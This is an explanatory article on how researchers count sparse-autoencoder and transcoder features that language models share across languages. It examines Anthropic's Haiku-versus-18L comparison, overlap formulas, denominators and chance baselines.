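# Measuring how many features a language model shares across languages

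## Features, sparse dictionaries and what it means for two languages to share a feature

A multilingual language model can give the same answer to a question in English, French or Chinese. Researchers want to know whether it uses the same internal parts each time or separate parts for each language. One method is to split the model's internal activity into components called features and count how many are active both on a text and on its translation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made such a count in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found more overlap in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) note in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* that if all languages use the same parts, one analysis of a model could cover every language. Otherwise, researchers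 would have to repeat the analysis for each.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, fragments of words or single characters) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the small open models that Bogdanov and Huang studied, the list has between 2,048 and 3,072 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network that works on each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the MLP step is $h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h)$. The running sum is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for each possible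 next token.

### Neurons and features

An MLP consists of neurons, each of which produces one number per token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so counting the ones that two languages share can be misleading. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A count of neurons active in both English and Korean could include that neuron even when the English dialogue and the Korean text were unrelated.

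Bricken and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A space with 2,048 dimensions can hold only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, so any further directions must overlap a little with the rest. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once.

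If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to look for combinations of coordinates. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that approximates the model's activity by adding up a few directions at a time. Each direction is a feature, and it tends to respond to one recognisable thing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe what each feature responded to, then checked how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other text. On average, features scored far higher than single coordinates of the residual stream, though the advantage was minimal in the last layer. Individual features varied a lot. One that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W scored 0.55, while another, for "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description did not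 help predict its activity.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to reconstruct the activity at one point in the model. The formulas below follow *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's open collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models.

The input is an activity vector $x$ with $n$ entries, for instance the residual stream at one token and one layer. An encoder multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which gives one score for each of $M$ features, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. An activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero:

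$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The common activation functions (ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU) differ in which scores they let through. Whatever remains above zero is the strength of the active features. The decoder uses these strengths as weights and adds up the matching directions $d_i$, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

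Training adjusts the matrices, over a very large number of activity vectors, to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of active features. Earlier SAEs, including those of Cunningham and colleagues, used the total strength of the active features instead of their number.

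A toy case shows why the sparsity penalty is needed. Suppose the activity is $x = (1.2,\ 1.6)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. The encoder scores each direction by its dot product with $x$, which gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Keeping only the highest-scoring direction gives $2.0 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, an exact reconstruction. Keeping all three gives $(2.4,\ 3.2)$, which is twice as large as $x$. A decoder trained to keep all three could correct for that, but it would then use three features to describe what one feature describes exactly.

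The loss has no term for language, so the SAE learns a single feature for "large" in English and French only if that helps it reconstruct the activity with few active features. People or other language models label the features afterwards by reading texts on which each one is active. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from whatever concepts the model itself uses. The distinction matters when counting features, because the count is of dictionary entries.

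Researchers describe a dictionary with three quantities.

- **Dictionary size**, or width, is the number of features $M$. Bricken and colleagues split the same 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries run from about 16,000 to about a million. A larger dictionary may divide one broad feature into several narrow ones.
- **L0** is the average number of features active on one token. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs aim for values between 10 and 150, so on any one token nearly the whole dictionary is silent.
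- **Reconstruction error** is the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce. One measure is the mean squared gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, divided by the gap that would result from always guessing the average activity. Another is how much worse the model predicts text when $\hat{x}$ takes the place of $x$.

More active features and a larger dictionary both reduce the reconstruction error. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a dictionary's overall quality, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge. An overlap count omits anything the dictionary misses, whether or not the languages share it.

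The Claude measurement used a different kind of dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An SAE reconstructs its own input. A CLT reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ just before the MLP of layer $\ell$ and predicts what the MLPs will put out, at that layer and at later ones. In the notation of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features $a^{\ell'}$ of every layer so far:

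$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

An SAE on the residual stream describes what information is present at a layer, and a CLT describes what the MLPs do with it. The CLT does not model attention. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 30 million features across all layers, of which roughly a hundred are active on a given token. When their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model replaced all of the model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

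### The idea "large" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues used three short prompts, in English, French and Chinese, to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small", "petit" and "小", and traced which features led to the answer with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Features for size become active on the word for "small". Later features represent the request for an opposite, and features after those make the model more likely to output "large". Features of all three kinds respond to text in many languages, and researchers call these shared features.

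Other features represent which language is in use. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in French text, or in Chinese text, and feed into features that promote a word in one language, such as the Chinese for "big". The shared features supply the concept "large", and the language-specific features determine whether the answer is the English, French or Chinese word.

A language-specific feature can be very selective. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran parallel texts (texts with the same meaning) in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B and found a feature in layer 10 with high average activity on Chinese and little on the other nine. Removing the top two features for a language worsened the model's predictions in that language much more than in others. These features respond to context as well as vocabulary.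 The Spanish feature became more active on a French or Korean noun when the words before it were Spanish.

How much of the "large" computation is shared depends on whether one counts active features or only influential ones. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) significantly influenced the answer on all three. Neither figure is a share of everything active in the model, since the 27 came from groups that already looked multilingual.

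### Three meanings of "shared"

In the weakest sense, a feature is shared if it is active on both texts. A researcher lists the features that count as active on each text, called its active set, and finds those in both sets. These features may have nothing to do with the texts' meaning. They might respond to the end of a sentence or to a number.

In a stricter sense, two languages share a feature only if it responds to content, so that it is active on a text and its translation but not on unrelated text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases in Gemma 3 27B. On average across layers, the features active on both sentences made up 0.39 of those active on either, compared with 0.13 when the Russian sentence was unrelated. Shared meaning therefore accounts for much of the overlap, but sentences with no common meaning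 still overlap about a third as much.

The comparison is between whole sets of features, so it does not show which features track the meaning. Karne also followed individual features that were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and had labels describing content. These features failed to respond to the Serbian version up to four times as often as they failed to respond to an English rewording, so a feature that English and Russian share may be missing in a third language.

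In the strictest sense, two languages share a feature only if it has the same effect on the model's output in both, which researchers can test only by changing the feature and seeing how the output changes. In the "large" prompts, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the right language each time, although the inserted features needed about six times their natural strength. Bogdanov and Huang swapped the strengths of the common features between two languages and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They point out that overlap scores cannot show whether a feature has the same effect in both languages.

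A feature can be active in several languages yet have little effect on the task being studied. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, searched Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 for features that trigger translation. In each model, 22 candidates appeared in all four combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese that they tried. They then doubled each feature or set it to zero, and scored the translations. Only one feature per model improved translations when doubled and worsened them when set to zero. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects, even in the settings where the search had found them. This suggests that they were active but never triggered translation, rather than that their function changed between languages. Some of them may have another function that the languages share.

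Most published fractions measure only whether features are active on both texts. An unrelated-text baseline, where there is one, gives some evidence of whether the set of features as a whole reflects meaning. Reported figures can also differ enormously in scale. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports 503 language-shared features out of 2 million in Llama 3.2 1B, or 0.025%. This figure is not comparable to one like Karne's because it is a share of the entire dictionary, most of which is inactive on any given text.

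### From texts to a percentage

Any figure for how many features two languages share depends on the choice of texts, dictionary, rule for calling a feature active, overlap formula, baseline, and models. Two studies from 2026 made different choices on all six.

| Choice | Karne | Bogdanov and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 300 sentences with translations and paraphrases | The model's own solutions to maths problems, in six languages |
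| Dictionary | Ready-made SAEs with 16,384 features | SAEs with 8,192 to 12,288 features, trained on those solutions |
| Active feature | Above zero on the last token | Among the 128 highest scores on a token, at matched distances from the end |
| Formula | Active in both, divided by active in either | Active in both, divided by 128 |
| Baseline | Unrelated sentences of similar length | Solutions to other problems, as a control when swapping features |
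| Models | Gemma 3 at three sizes, and Llama 3.1 8B | Five models from four families, 1.7 to 4 billion parameters |

A different choice in any row can change the percentage even when the model stays the same. This especially affects comparisons between a small and a large model, because each needs its own dictionary, trained on that model's activity. A difference in overlap may therefore come from the models or from their dictionaries.

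## The Claude measurement: overlap in a small and a larger model

Anthropic's researchers counted the features shared across languages in two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model, and 18L, a research model with 18 layers. Lindsey and colleagues did this at the end of their case study on "small" and "large" to find out whether the sharing they had seen in a few short prompts was typical.

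Before measuring overlap, Lindsey and colleagues looked at three more questions in English, French and Chinese: the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. For each question they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the answer. In all three languages, features for "Peru" and for "capitals" led to features that promote "Lima". According to a figure caption, shared features like these made up only 0.8–2.6% of the nodes in a graph, but 10–58% of the paths passed through them.

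A few shared features can therefore account for much of a computation. An overlap count can understate their role, because every active feature counts once, whatever its influence. It can also overstate their role. Of the 20 multilingual features active on all three "large" prompts, only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning, which removes the features that matter least to the answer. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A feature missing from a pruned graph may still have had a weak effect.

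### How the experiment worked

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether features are shared in the stricter sense, meaning that they respond to a text and its translation but not to unrelated text. The experiment had four steps.

1. They collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics, and Claude translated them into French and Chinese. A model's translations may follow the original more closely than a human translator's would.
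2. For each version of a paragraph, they listed every feature that was active anywhere in the text. A feature active on a single token counted as much as one active throughout, so longer texts tend to give longer lists.
3. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This is the Jaccard overlap, which is lower than the shared fraction unless the two lists are identical or have nothing in common.
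4. They calculated the same score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, as a baseline.

As an invented example, suppose 400 features in one layer are active on an English paragraph, 400 are active on its French translation, and 150 are active on both. Then 650 different features are active on at least one version, and the overlap is 150/650, or 0.23. If an unrelated French paragraph also activates 400 features, 50 of which match the English ones, the baseline is 50/750, or 0.07. The difference between 0.23 and 0.07 is the evidence that the features respond to what the paragraph is about.

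The layer-by-layer scores need careful interpretation because a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature counts only in the layer where it reads the residual stream, even if it also contributes to later ones. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model has to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The CLT represented the whole chain with features in layer 1.

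A concept that persists through the model may therefore count in only one of the layers where it is present. The scores reflect where the dictionary places shared features, not how much shared information each layer contains. Using a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer could give a differently shaped curve for the same model, because each one would have to represent the concept again.

### Results by layer and language pair

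Lindsey and colleagues plotted the scores in three panels, one for each pair of languages. Each panel has a curve and a baseline for Haiku and for 18L. The horizontal axis gives depth as a fraction of the model's total depth, so that models with different numbers of layers line up. The vertical axis has marks only from 0 to 0.3, so even where overlap was highest, well under half of the features active in either version were active in both. Neither the text nor the caption gives exact values.

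Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Lindsey and colleagues connect this to an existing hypothesis that early layers assemble tokens into words and concepts, and late layers turn concepts back into tokens. For example, the French word "contraire" ("opposite") is split into two tokens for Haiku, "contr" and "aire". The model has to combine them before the multilingual features for opposites can activate. In the last layers it has to produce a French word, and features that promote French words don't help it answer in Chinese.

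Haiku had more overlap than 18L. The gap between the models was widest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet. Both models had more overlap for English–French than for those pairs.

The pairs that include Chinese are probably better evidence than the English-French pair. English and French spell many words alike, so a feature that responds to a particular string of letters could be active on both versions of a paragraph without representing its meaning. This is much less likely between French and Chinese, although numerals and names in Latin letters can still match. The baseline does not remove these matches, because an unrelated paragraph will usually contain different names and numbers. If spelling explained most of Haiku's advantage, the advantage should be largest for English and French, but it was smallest there.

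A model can have high overlap between languages and still treat one of them as its default. The formula gives the same score whichever language comes first, so it cannot detect a default. Lindsey and colleagues concluded from the attribution graphs that English is Haiku's default in some respects. For instance, the multilingual features for "large" often promote the English word more directly than its French or Chinese equivalent.

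### "More than twice"

In the paper, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that Haiku shows "a higher degree of generalization" than the smaller model, but they gave no ratio. Anthropic's public announcement from the same day, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), makes the stronger claim that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features" between languages as a smaller model does.

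The announcement does not explain how Anthropic calculated "twice", and the experiment allows several ways to do it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the overlap in a middle layer is 0.24 for Haiku and 0.14 for 18L, and both baselines are 0.05.

| Quantity | Haiku | 18L | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| Jaccard overlap minus baseline | 0.19 | 0.09 | 2.1 |
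| Share of one text's active features, if both texts activate equally many | 0.39 | 0.25 | 1.6 |

Only the second row would justify "more than twice". The third is closest to the literal meaning of "proportion of its features", and it is the hardest to double. If the Jaccard overlap rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the shared fraction rises only from 0.18 to 0.33. A fourth reading, in which the proportion is of all features in the dictionary, does not fit the experiment, which counted only features active on the paragraphs.

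The ratio also depends on which layers and languages are compared. In the first and last layers, where overlap is low, a tiny difference can produce a large ratio (0.02 is twice 0.01). The claim is least likely to come from the English–French pair, where the two models are closest. It most likely rests on the Jaccard overlap for one or both of the Chinese pairs in the middle layers, with or without subtracting the baseline. If Haiku's unadjusted overlap reached 0.3 on the plotted scale, 18L's would have to stay below 0.15 for Haiku's to be more than double. "More than twice" may well be accurate for those pairs, but it is not a general figure for how much more Haiku shares.

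Anthropic also wrote in the announcement that "shared circuitry" increases with model scale. Circuitry would include the connections between features, but the paragraph experiment recorded only which features were active. Lindsey and colleagues did trace connections in Haiku for a handful of short prompts, though they describe no comparison of those connections with 18L's.

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the experiment by saying that multilingual features make up a growing share of a model's representations with scale. This claim goes further than two models can support, because any difference between the small model and the larger one besides size could also explain the result. They are more careful in one respect in their discussion, where they suggest a link between general representations and a model's capabilities.

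### The two models and their dictionaries

18L and Haiku differ in several such ways. 18L had only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, while Haiku also had fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. 18L still correctly answered 98.6% of a set of two-digit addition problems, against 100% for Haiku, though Ameisen and colleagues had to put "calc:" in front of the problems to get good results from 18L.

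They trained several CLTs for each model. These are the settings and results for the largest ones:

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| L0 (average active features per token) | 88 | 235 |
| Active features per million in the dictionary | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Text used to train the dictionary | Pretraining data, about 3 billion tokens | Pretraining and fine-tuning data, about 16 billion tokens |
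| Sparsity penalty | The same for every dictionary size | Higher for larger dictionaries |

The third row follows from the first two and shows that the two dictionaries are about equally sparse relative to their size, even though a token activates almost three times as many features in Haiku's.

Ameisen and colleagues observed that features appear to become less general as a CLT grows. If that also applies across languages, Haiku's 30-million-feature dictionary should contain more features specific to one language, which would make its measured overlap too low. By this argument, the true gap between the models would be larger than the measured one.

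But Haiku presumably also has more to represent. Its dictionary is three times as large as the smaller model's, yet leaves almost twice as much of the MLP output unexplained, so it may be coarser relative to the model. A coarser dictionary might have one feature for "large" where a finer one would have separate features for the English and Chinese words. Sharing features in this way would raise Haiku's overlap. The published figures do not show which effect is stronger.

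The higher L0 could also raise Haiku's score. When more features are active on each token, the list for each paragraph is longer, and common features with little connection to the topic are more likely to appear on both lists. The baseline should show much of this effect, since such features would also be active on unrelated paragraphs. The gap between each model's curve and its own baseline is therefore more informative than the gap between the two models' curves.

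The reconstruction error adds uncertainty that the baseline cannot reduce. Measured by normalised error, the count leaves out roughly a fifth of what Haiku's MLPs compute and a ninth of what 18L's compute. Haiku's measured overlap is too high if the missing part is mostly specific to single languages, and too low if it is mostly shared.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that looking for the same features in different contexts gives only a lower bound on how far a model generalises, because two distinct features may contribute to the same mechanism. This is a reasonable defence of a low score for a single model, but it doesn't help much when comparing two, because two lower bounds put no limit on the difference between the true values. If the method misses more sharing in 18L than in Haiku, it will show a gap between the models even when they share features to the same extent.

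### What Anthropic did not publish

Lindsey and colleagues used the 30-million-feature dictionary for Haiku. They do not say which 18L dictionary they used for the overlap count, so the left-hand column of the table above applies to the experiment only if they chose the largest. If they chose a smaller one, the two models' dictionaries would differ in size by more than a factor of three, and the reconstruction error for 18L would be higher than 11.5%.

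The few sentences describing the experiment omit the number of paragraphs, their length, the version of Claude that translated them and how unrelated paragraphs were paired. They also don't give the exact threshold for calling a feature active, but "above zero" is the natural reading because the CLT's activation function sets weak features to exactly zero. If both models received the same texts, most of these omissions matter less for comparing Haiku with 18L than for comparing Anthropic's scores with other researchers'.

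The missing information about the models themselves is more serious. Anthropic does not give a parameter count for either one, so the result cannot be expressed as an increase in overlap for a given increase in size. It also does not give the proportions of English, French and Chinese in their training data. If 18L was trained on much less Chinese than Haiku was, it may have had less opportunity to learn features that connect Chinese with the other two languages. That would produce a gap between the models concentrated in the Chinese pairs, which is what Lindsey and colleagues found. A small model trained on more Chinese might not show that gap.

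Outside researchers cannot check these possibilities directly, because neither model is open. Anthropic could check them by training dictionaries with matched settings for several models that differ only in size, or by repeating the count on later versions of Claude. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published the same measurement for any later model.

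## Overlap formulas, denominators and baselines

Researchers outside Anthropic have measured how many features open models share across languages, using different formulas. Some formulas compare the features active on two texts, while others score one feature at a time over a large collection of text. A researcher can report the same set of shared features as 1% or 90%, depending on the denominator.

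### Jaccard overlap and shared fraction

Let $A$ be the active set of a text and $B$ the active set of its translation. Lindsey and colleagues and Karne used the Jaccard overlap $J$. Bogdanov and Huang calculated it too, but they sorted their models by the shared fraction $f$:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad\qquad f = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

Both formulas have the number of common features on top. If each text activates $a$ features and $c$ of them are common, the union contains $2a - c$, because adding the two sets together counts the common features twice. Dividing top and bottom by $a$ then gives a conversion in both directions:

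$$J = \frac{c}{2a - c} = \frac{f}{2 - f} \qquad\qquad f = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

Suppose each text activates 1,000 features and 400 are common. The shared fraction is 400/1,000, or 0.40. The Jaccard overlap is 400/1,600, or 0.25.

A claim of doubling, like Anthropic's "more than twice", therefore depends on the formula. If $J$ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, $f$ rises from 0.33 to 0.57, only 1.7 times as much. The Jaccard overlap always gives the larger ratio, although the two ratios are nearly equal when overlap is only a few percent.

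When the active sets are equal in size, $J$ rises whenever $f$ does, so the conversion never changes which of two overlaps is higher. Using $J$ instead of $f$ can therefore exaggerate a rise with model size, but it cannot create one, apart from small effects of averaging.

Overlap is harder to interpret when the sets differ in size. Suppose an English text activates 1,000 features, its Chinese translation activates 500, and 400 features are active for both. The shared features make up 0.40 of the English set but 0.80 of the Chinese set, and $J$ is 400/1,100, or 0.36. Even if the English text activated all 500 Chinese features, $J$ would be only 0.5.

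Such differences are likely when researchers count every feature active anywhere in a text, as Lindsey and colleagues did, because tokenizers split some languages into more tokens than others. In Karne's data, the average English sentence had 26 tokens, its Russian translation 36 and its Serbian translation in Cyrillic 45. A larger model could get a higher Jaccard overlap just because its tokenizer treated languages more evenly. Karne, who counted features only on the last token, found no relation between differences in token count and the size of the active sets.

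The conversion puts published figures on one scale. Bogdanov and Huang reported shared fractions and Karne reported Jaccard overlaps, so the other figure in each row below is converted. The converted figures are approximate because the published ones are averages.

| Model | Shared fraction | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0.77–0.92 |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, deepest layers tested | 50–62% | 0.33–0.45 |
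| Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, shallowest layers tested | 11–15% | 0.06–0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 0.02–0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Karne, average over layers) | 56% | 0.39 |

Differences in formula explain little of this spread. The results for two Gemma 3 models still differ widely after conversion to the same formula, and the measurements used different texts, dictionaries and rules for counting a feature as active.

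### Scores for single features

An overlap needs a text and its translation. A score for a single feature needs only a collection of text in each language.

One such score is an entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, took sequences of 16 tokens in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. For each feature they counted the sequences $A_l$ in language $l$ on which it was active at least once. They turned the counts into shares $p_l$ and calculated the entropy of those shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

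$$p_l = \frac{A_l}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}} \qquad\qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one active equally often in all five scores 1. A feature whose activity is split evenly between two languages scores 0.43. One with 90% of its activity in English and the rest spread evenly over the other four languages still scores 0.29.

Harrasse and colleagues used these scores to plot how multilingual each layer is. They multiplied each feature's score by how often the feature is active, so frequent features dominate the result. A feature for commas would score close to 1 and count heavily, although it has nothing to do with what a text means. Scores were also consistently lower when calculated from only the 100 sequences on which a feature was strongest, rather than from a large general sample.

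SAE-LAPE, the method introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, also starts from an entropy, but of activation probabilities. The activation probability is the share of a language's tokens on which a feature is active. The method then sorts features by two rules:

1. It keeps a feature only if, in at least one of 15 languages, the feature is active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples.
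2. It assigns the feature to every language in which its activation probability is at least half of its highest value. A feature assigned to one language is language-specific, and a feature assigned to several is language-shared.

By these rules, a feature active on 40% of English tokens and 15% of French tokens is specific to English if its rates in the other languages are lower still. A count of features active anywhere in a paragraph would almost certainly include it for both the English and the French version.

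Deng and colleagues used no threshold at all. Their monolinguality score for a feature $s$ and a language $L$ is a difference between two average strengths:

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

Here $\mu$ is the feature's average strength on text in language $L$, and $\gamma$ is the average of its strengths in the other nine languages. The score is good for finding the features that respond most to one language, but it does not measure whether they respond only to that language. A feature with an average strength of 50 in Spanish and 40 in every other language scores 10, so it ranks above a feature with an average strength of 8 in Spanish and zero elsewhere, which scores 8.

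A feature can also rank high for two languages at once. If its strength is $s$ in both French and Spanish and zero in the other eight languages, its French score is $s - s/9$, or 89% of what it would be if its strength in Spanish were also zero. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish. "Language-specific" in this ranking can therefore mean specific to a small group of related languages.

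### Overlap among the top features for a task

Some researchers pick the features most useful for a task in each language and compare the lists. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each of five languages to detect toxic text from the SAE features of Gemma 2 9B. They then calculated the Jaccard overlap between the classifiers' top 20 features.

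Overlap with the English list ranged from 0.06 for Chinese to 0.24 for Russian, or about 2 and 8 shared features out of 20. Low overlap does not show that the model represents toxicity separately in each language, because the classifier trained on English still worked well on Russian text. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.89, against 0.97 for the classifier trained on Russian. It did much worse on Chinese text, scoring 0.59 against 0.86 for the classifier trained on Chinese.

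A likely reason for the low overlap is that several features carry similar information. A classifier can put its weight on any of them, so two languages may have different lists even if all the features are active in both. Gallifant and colleagues also found that the list depends on the selection method. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, they compared a classifier's top 20 features with the 20 whose average activity differed most between toxic and harmless text. The two lists had little in common, and the agreement disappeared as they added training data.

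*Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to toxicity features in Qwen3 models and reports that overlap varies considerably between language pairs. Such figures describe a handful of features chosen for one purpose, so they are not directly comparable with the overlap between all features active on two texts.

### What the shared features are a fraction of

SAE-LAPE labels 503 features as language-shared, which is 0.025% of the features in the dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B. Bogdanov and Huang found that Gemma 3 4B shares around 90% of its active features. Most of the gap comes from dividing by all dictionary features in the first case and only active features in the second.

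Swapping the denominators shows this. Every feature that passes SAE-LAPE's frequency rule is either language-specific or language-shared. In total, 1,043 features pass, of which 540 are language-specific and 503 are language-shared.

| Features counted as shared | Number | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent in several languages (Llama 3.2 1B) | 503 | about 2 million in the dictionaries | 0.025% |
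| Frequent in several languages (Llama 3.2 1B) | 503 | 1,043 that pass the frequency rule | 48% |
| Active at matching points in two solutions (Gemma 3 4B) | about 115 | 10,240 in the dictionary | 1.1% |
| Active at matching points in two solutions (Gemma 3 4B) | about 115 | 128 active | 90% |

SAE-LAPE could not have found that a large share of the dictionary was language-shared, however multilingual the model was. Each layer's dictionary has 131,072 features, and at most 32 are active on any token, so the activation probabilities of a layer's features add up to at most 32 for a given language. If each feature that passes has a probability above 0.1, fewer than 320 features can pass, or 0.24% of the dictionary. The language-shared share would stay below 0.24% even if all 15 languages used the same frequent features.

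Most of the other features are almost never active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, 95% of the activation probabilities were below 0.0007, or about one token in 1,400. A feature for volcanoes would fail the frequency rule in every language, even if it were active on every mention of a volcano in all 15. The count of 503 therefore covers very common features that several languages use and leaves out nearly all features for particular subjects.

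Dividing by the size of the whole dictionary is particularly unsuitable for comparing models of different sizes. If a larger model has the same number of active and shared features as a smaller one but a dictionary three times as large, its shared fraction will be a third of the smaller model's. It would seem to share less across languages only because its dictionary has more entries.

Researchers can also count how many concepts have a multilingual feature. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B and looked for features that represent grammatical number, gender and tense. These concepts often had features shared across many languages. A model could score high on this measure even if most of its other active features were specific to one language.

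In an appendix, Harrasse and colleagues report overlaps with English of about 77–84%, which do not fit their stated formula. The formula divides the number of frequent features specific to both of two languages by the number specific to the first. They define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences on which it is active are in that language, so a feature can be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences are in each. The overlap should therefore be close to zero, and the published figures must come from some other calculation.

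### Chance and common features

Some features will be active on both texts even if the texts are unrelated. The simplest estimate of how many treats each active set as a random draw. If both texts activate $a$ features out of a dictionary of $M$, each feature in the first set has a probability of $a/M$ of being in the second, so the expected number in common is $a^2/M$. Putting that into the Jaccard formula gives

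$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{a^2/M}{2a - a^2/M} = \frac{a}{2M - a}$$

In Karne's main experiment, the dictionary had 16,384 features, and about 22 were active in one middle layer on the last token of a text. For random draws, the formula gives an overlap of 22/32,746, or about 0.0007. Karne measured an overlap of 0.13 between English sentences and unrelated Russian ones, which is almost 200 times as high. At that overlap, two texts share about 5 of their 22 active features, while random draws would share 0.03 on average.

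The random estimate is so far off because it treats all features as equally common. If feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of texts, the expected number in common between two unrelated texts is

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

Squaring gives common features far more influence than rare ones. A feature active on half of all texts contributes 0.25 to the sum, as much as 2,500 features each active on 1% of texts. Five features active on every text are enough to explain Karne's baseline, because they would give an overlap of about 5/(44 − 5), or 0.13, even if the remaining 17 features were random. Twenty features each active on half of all texts would have the same effect.

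Karne followed content-labelled features across languages. These features were also active on an unrelated English sentence about 22% of the time in layer 16 and 5.5% of the time in layer 53, near the end of the model. A feature picked at random from the dictionary would be active about 0.1% of the time. So even features with a specific-sounding label contribute to the overlap between unrelated texts, especially in earlier layers.

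A better estimate of chance overlap takes into account how often each feature is active. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this for a related problem, comparing the features active in different models on the same text. Its dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time, so two random draws of 128 would have 0.5 features in common on average. Shuffling features only among others of similar frequency raises the figure to about 3. That is probably still too low, because the shuffle sorts features into ten frequency groups and ignores the differences within each group.

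A higher overlap than random draws give is therefore weak evidence of shared meaning. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which also compares different models, reports an overlap of about 0.6, compared with about 0.001 for random draws. A gap that large clearly shows some agreement, but it does not show how much of the agreement comes from features that are active on almost any text.

The same doubt applies to Bogdanov and Huang's shared fractions, from which they subtracted no baseline. Llama 3.2 3B's shared fraction of 4–6% is above the 1% expected from random draws, but common features alone might account for it. They might also account for much of the 87–96% in Gemma.

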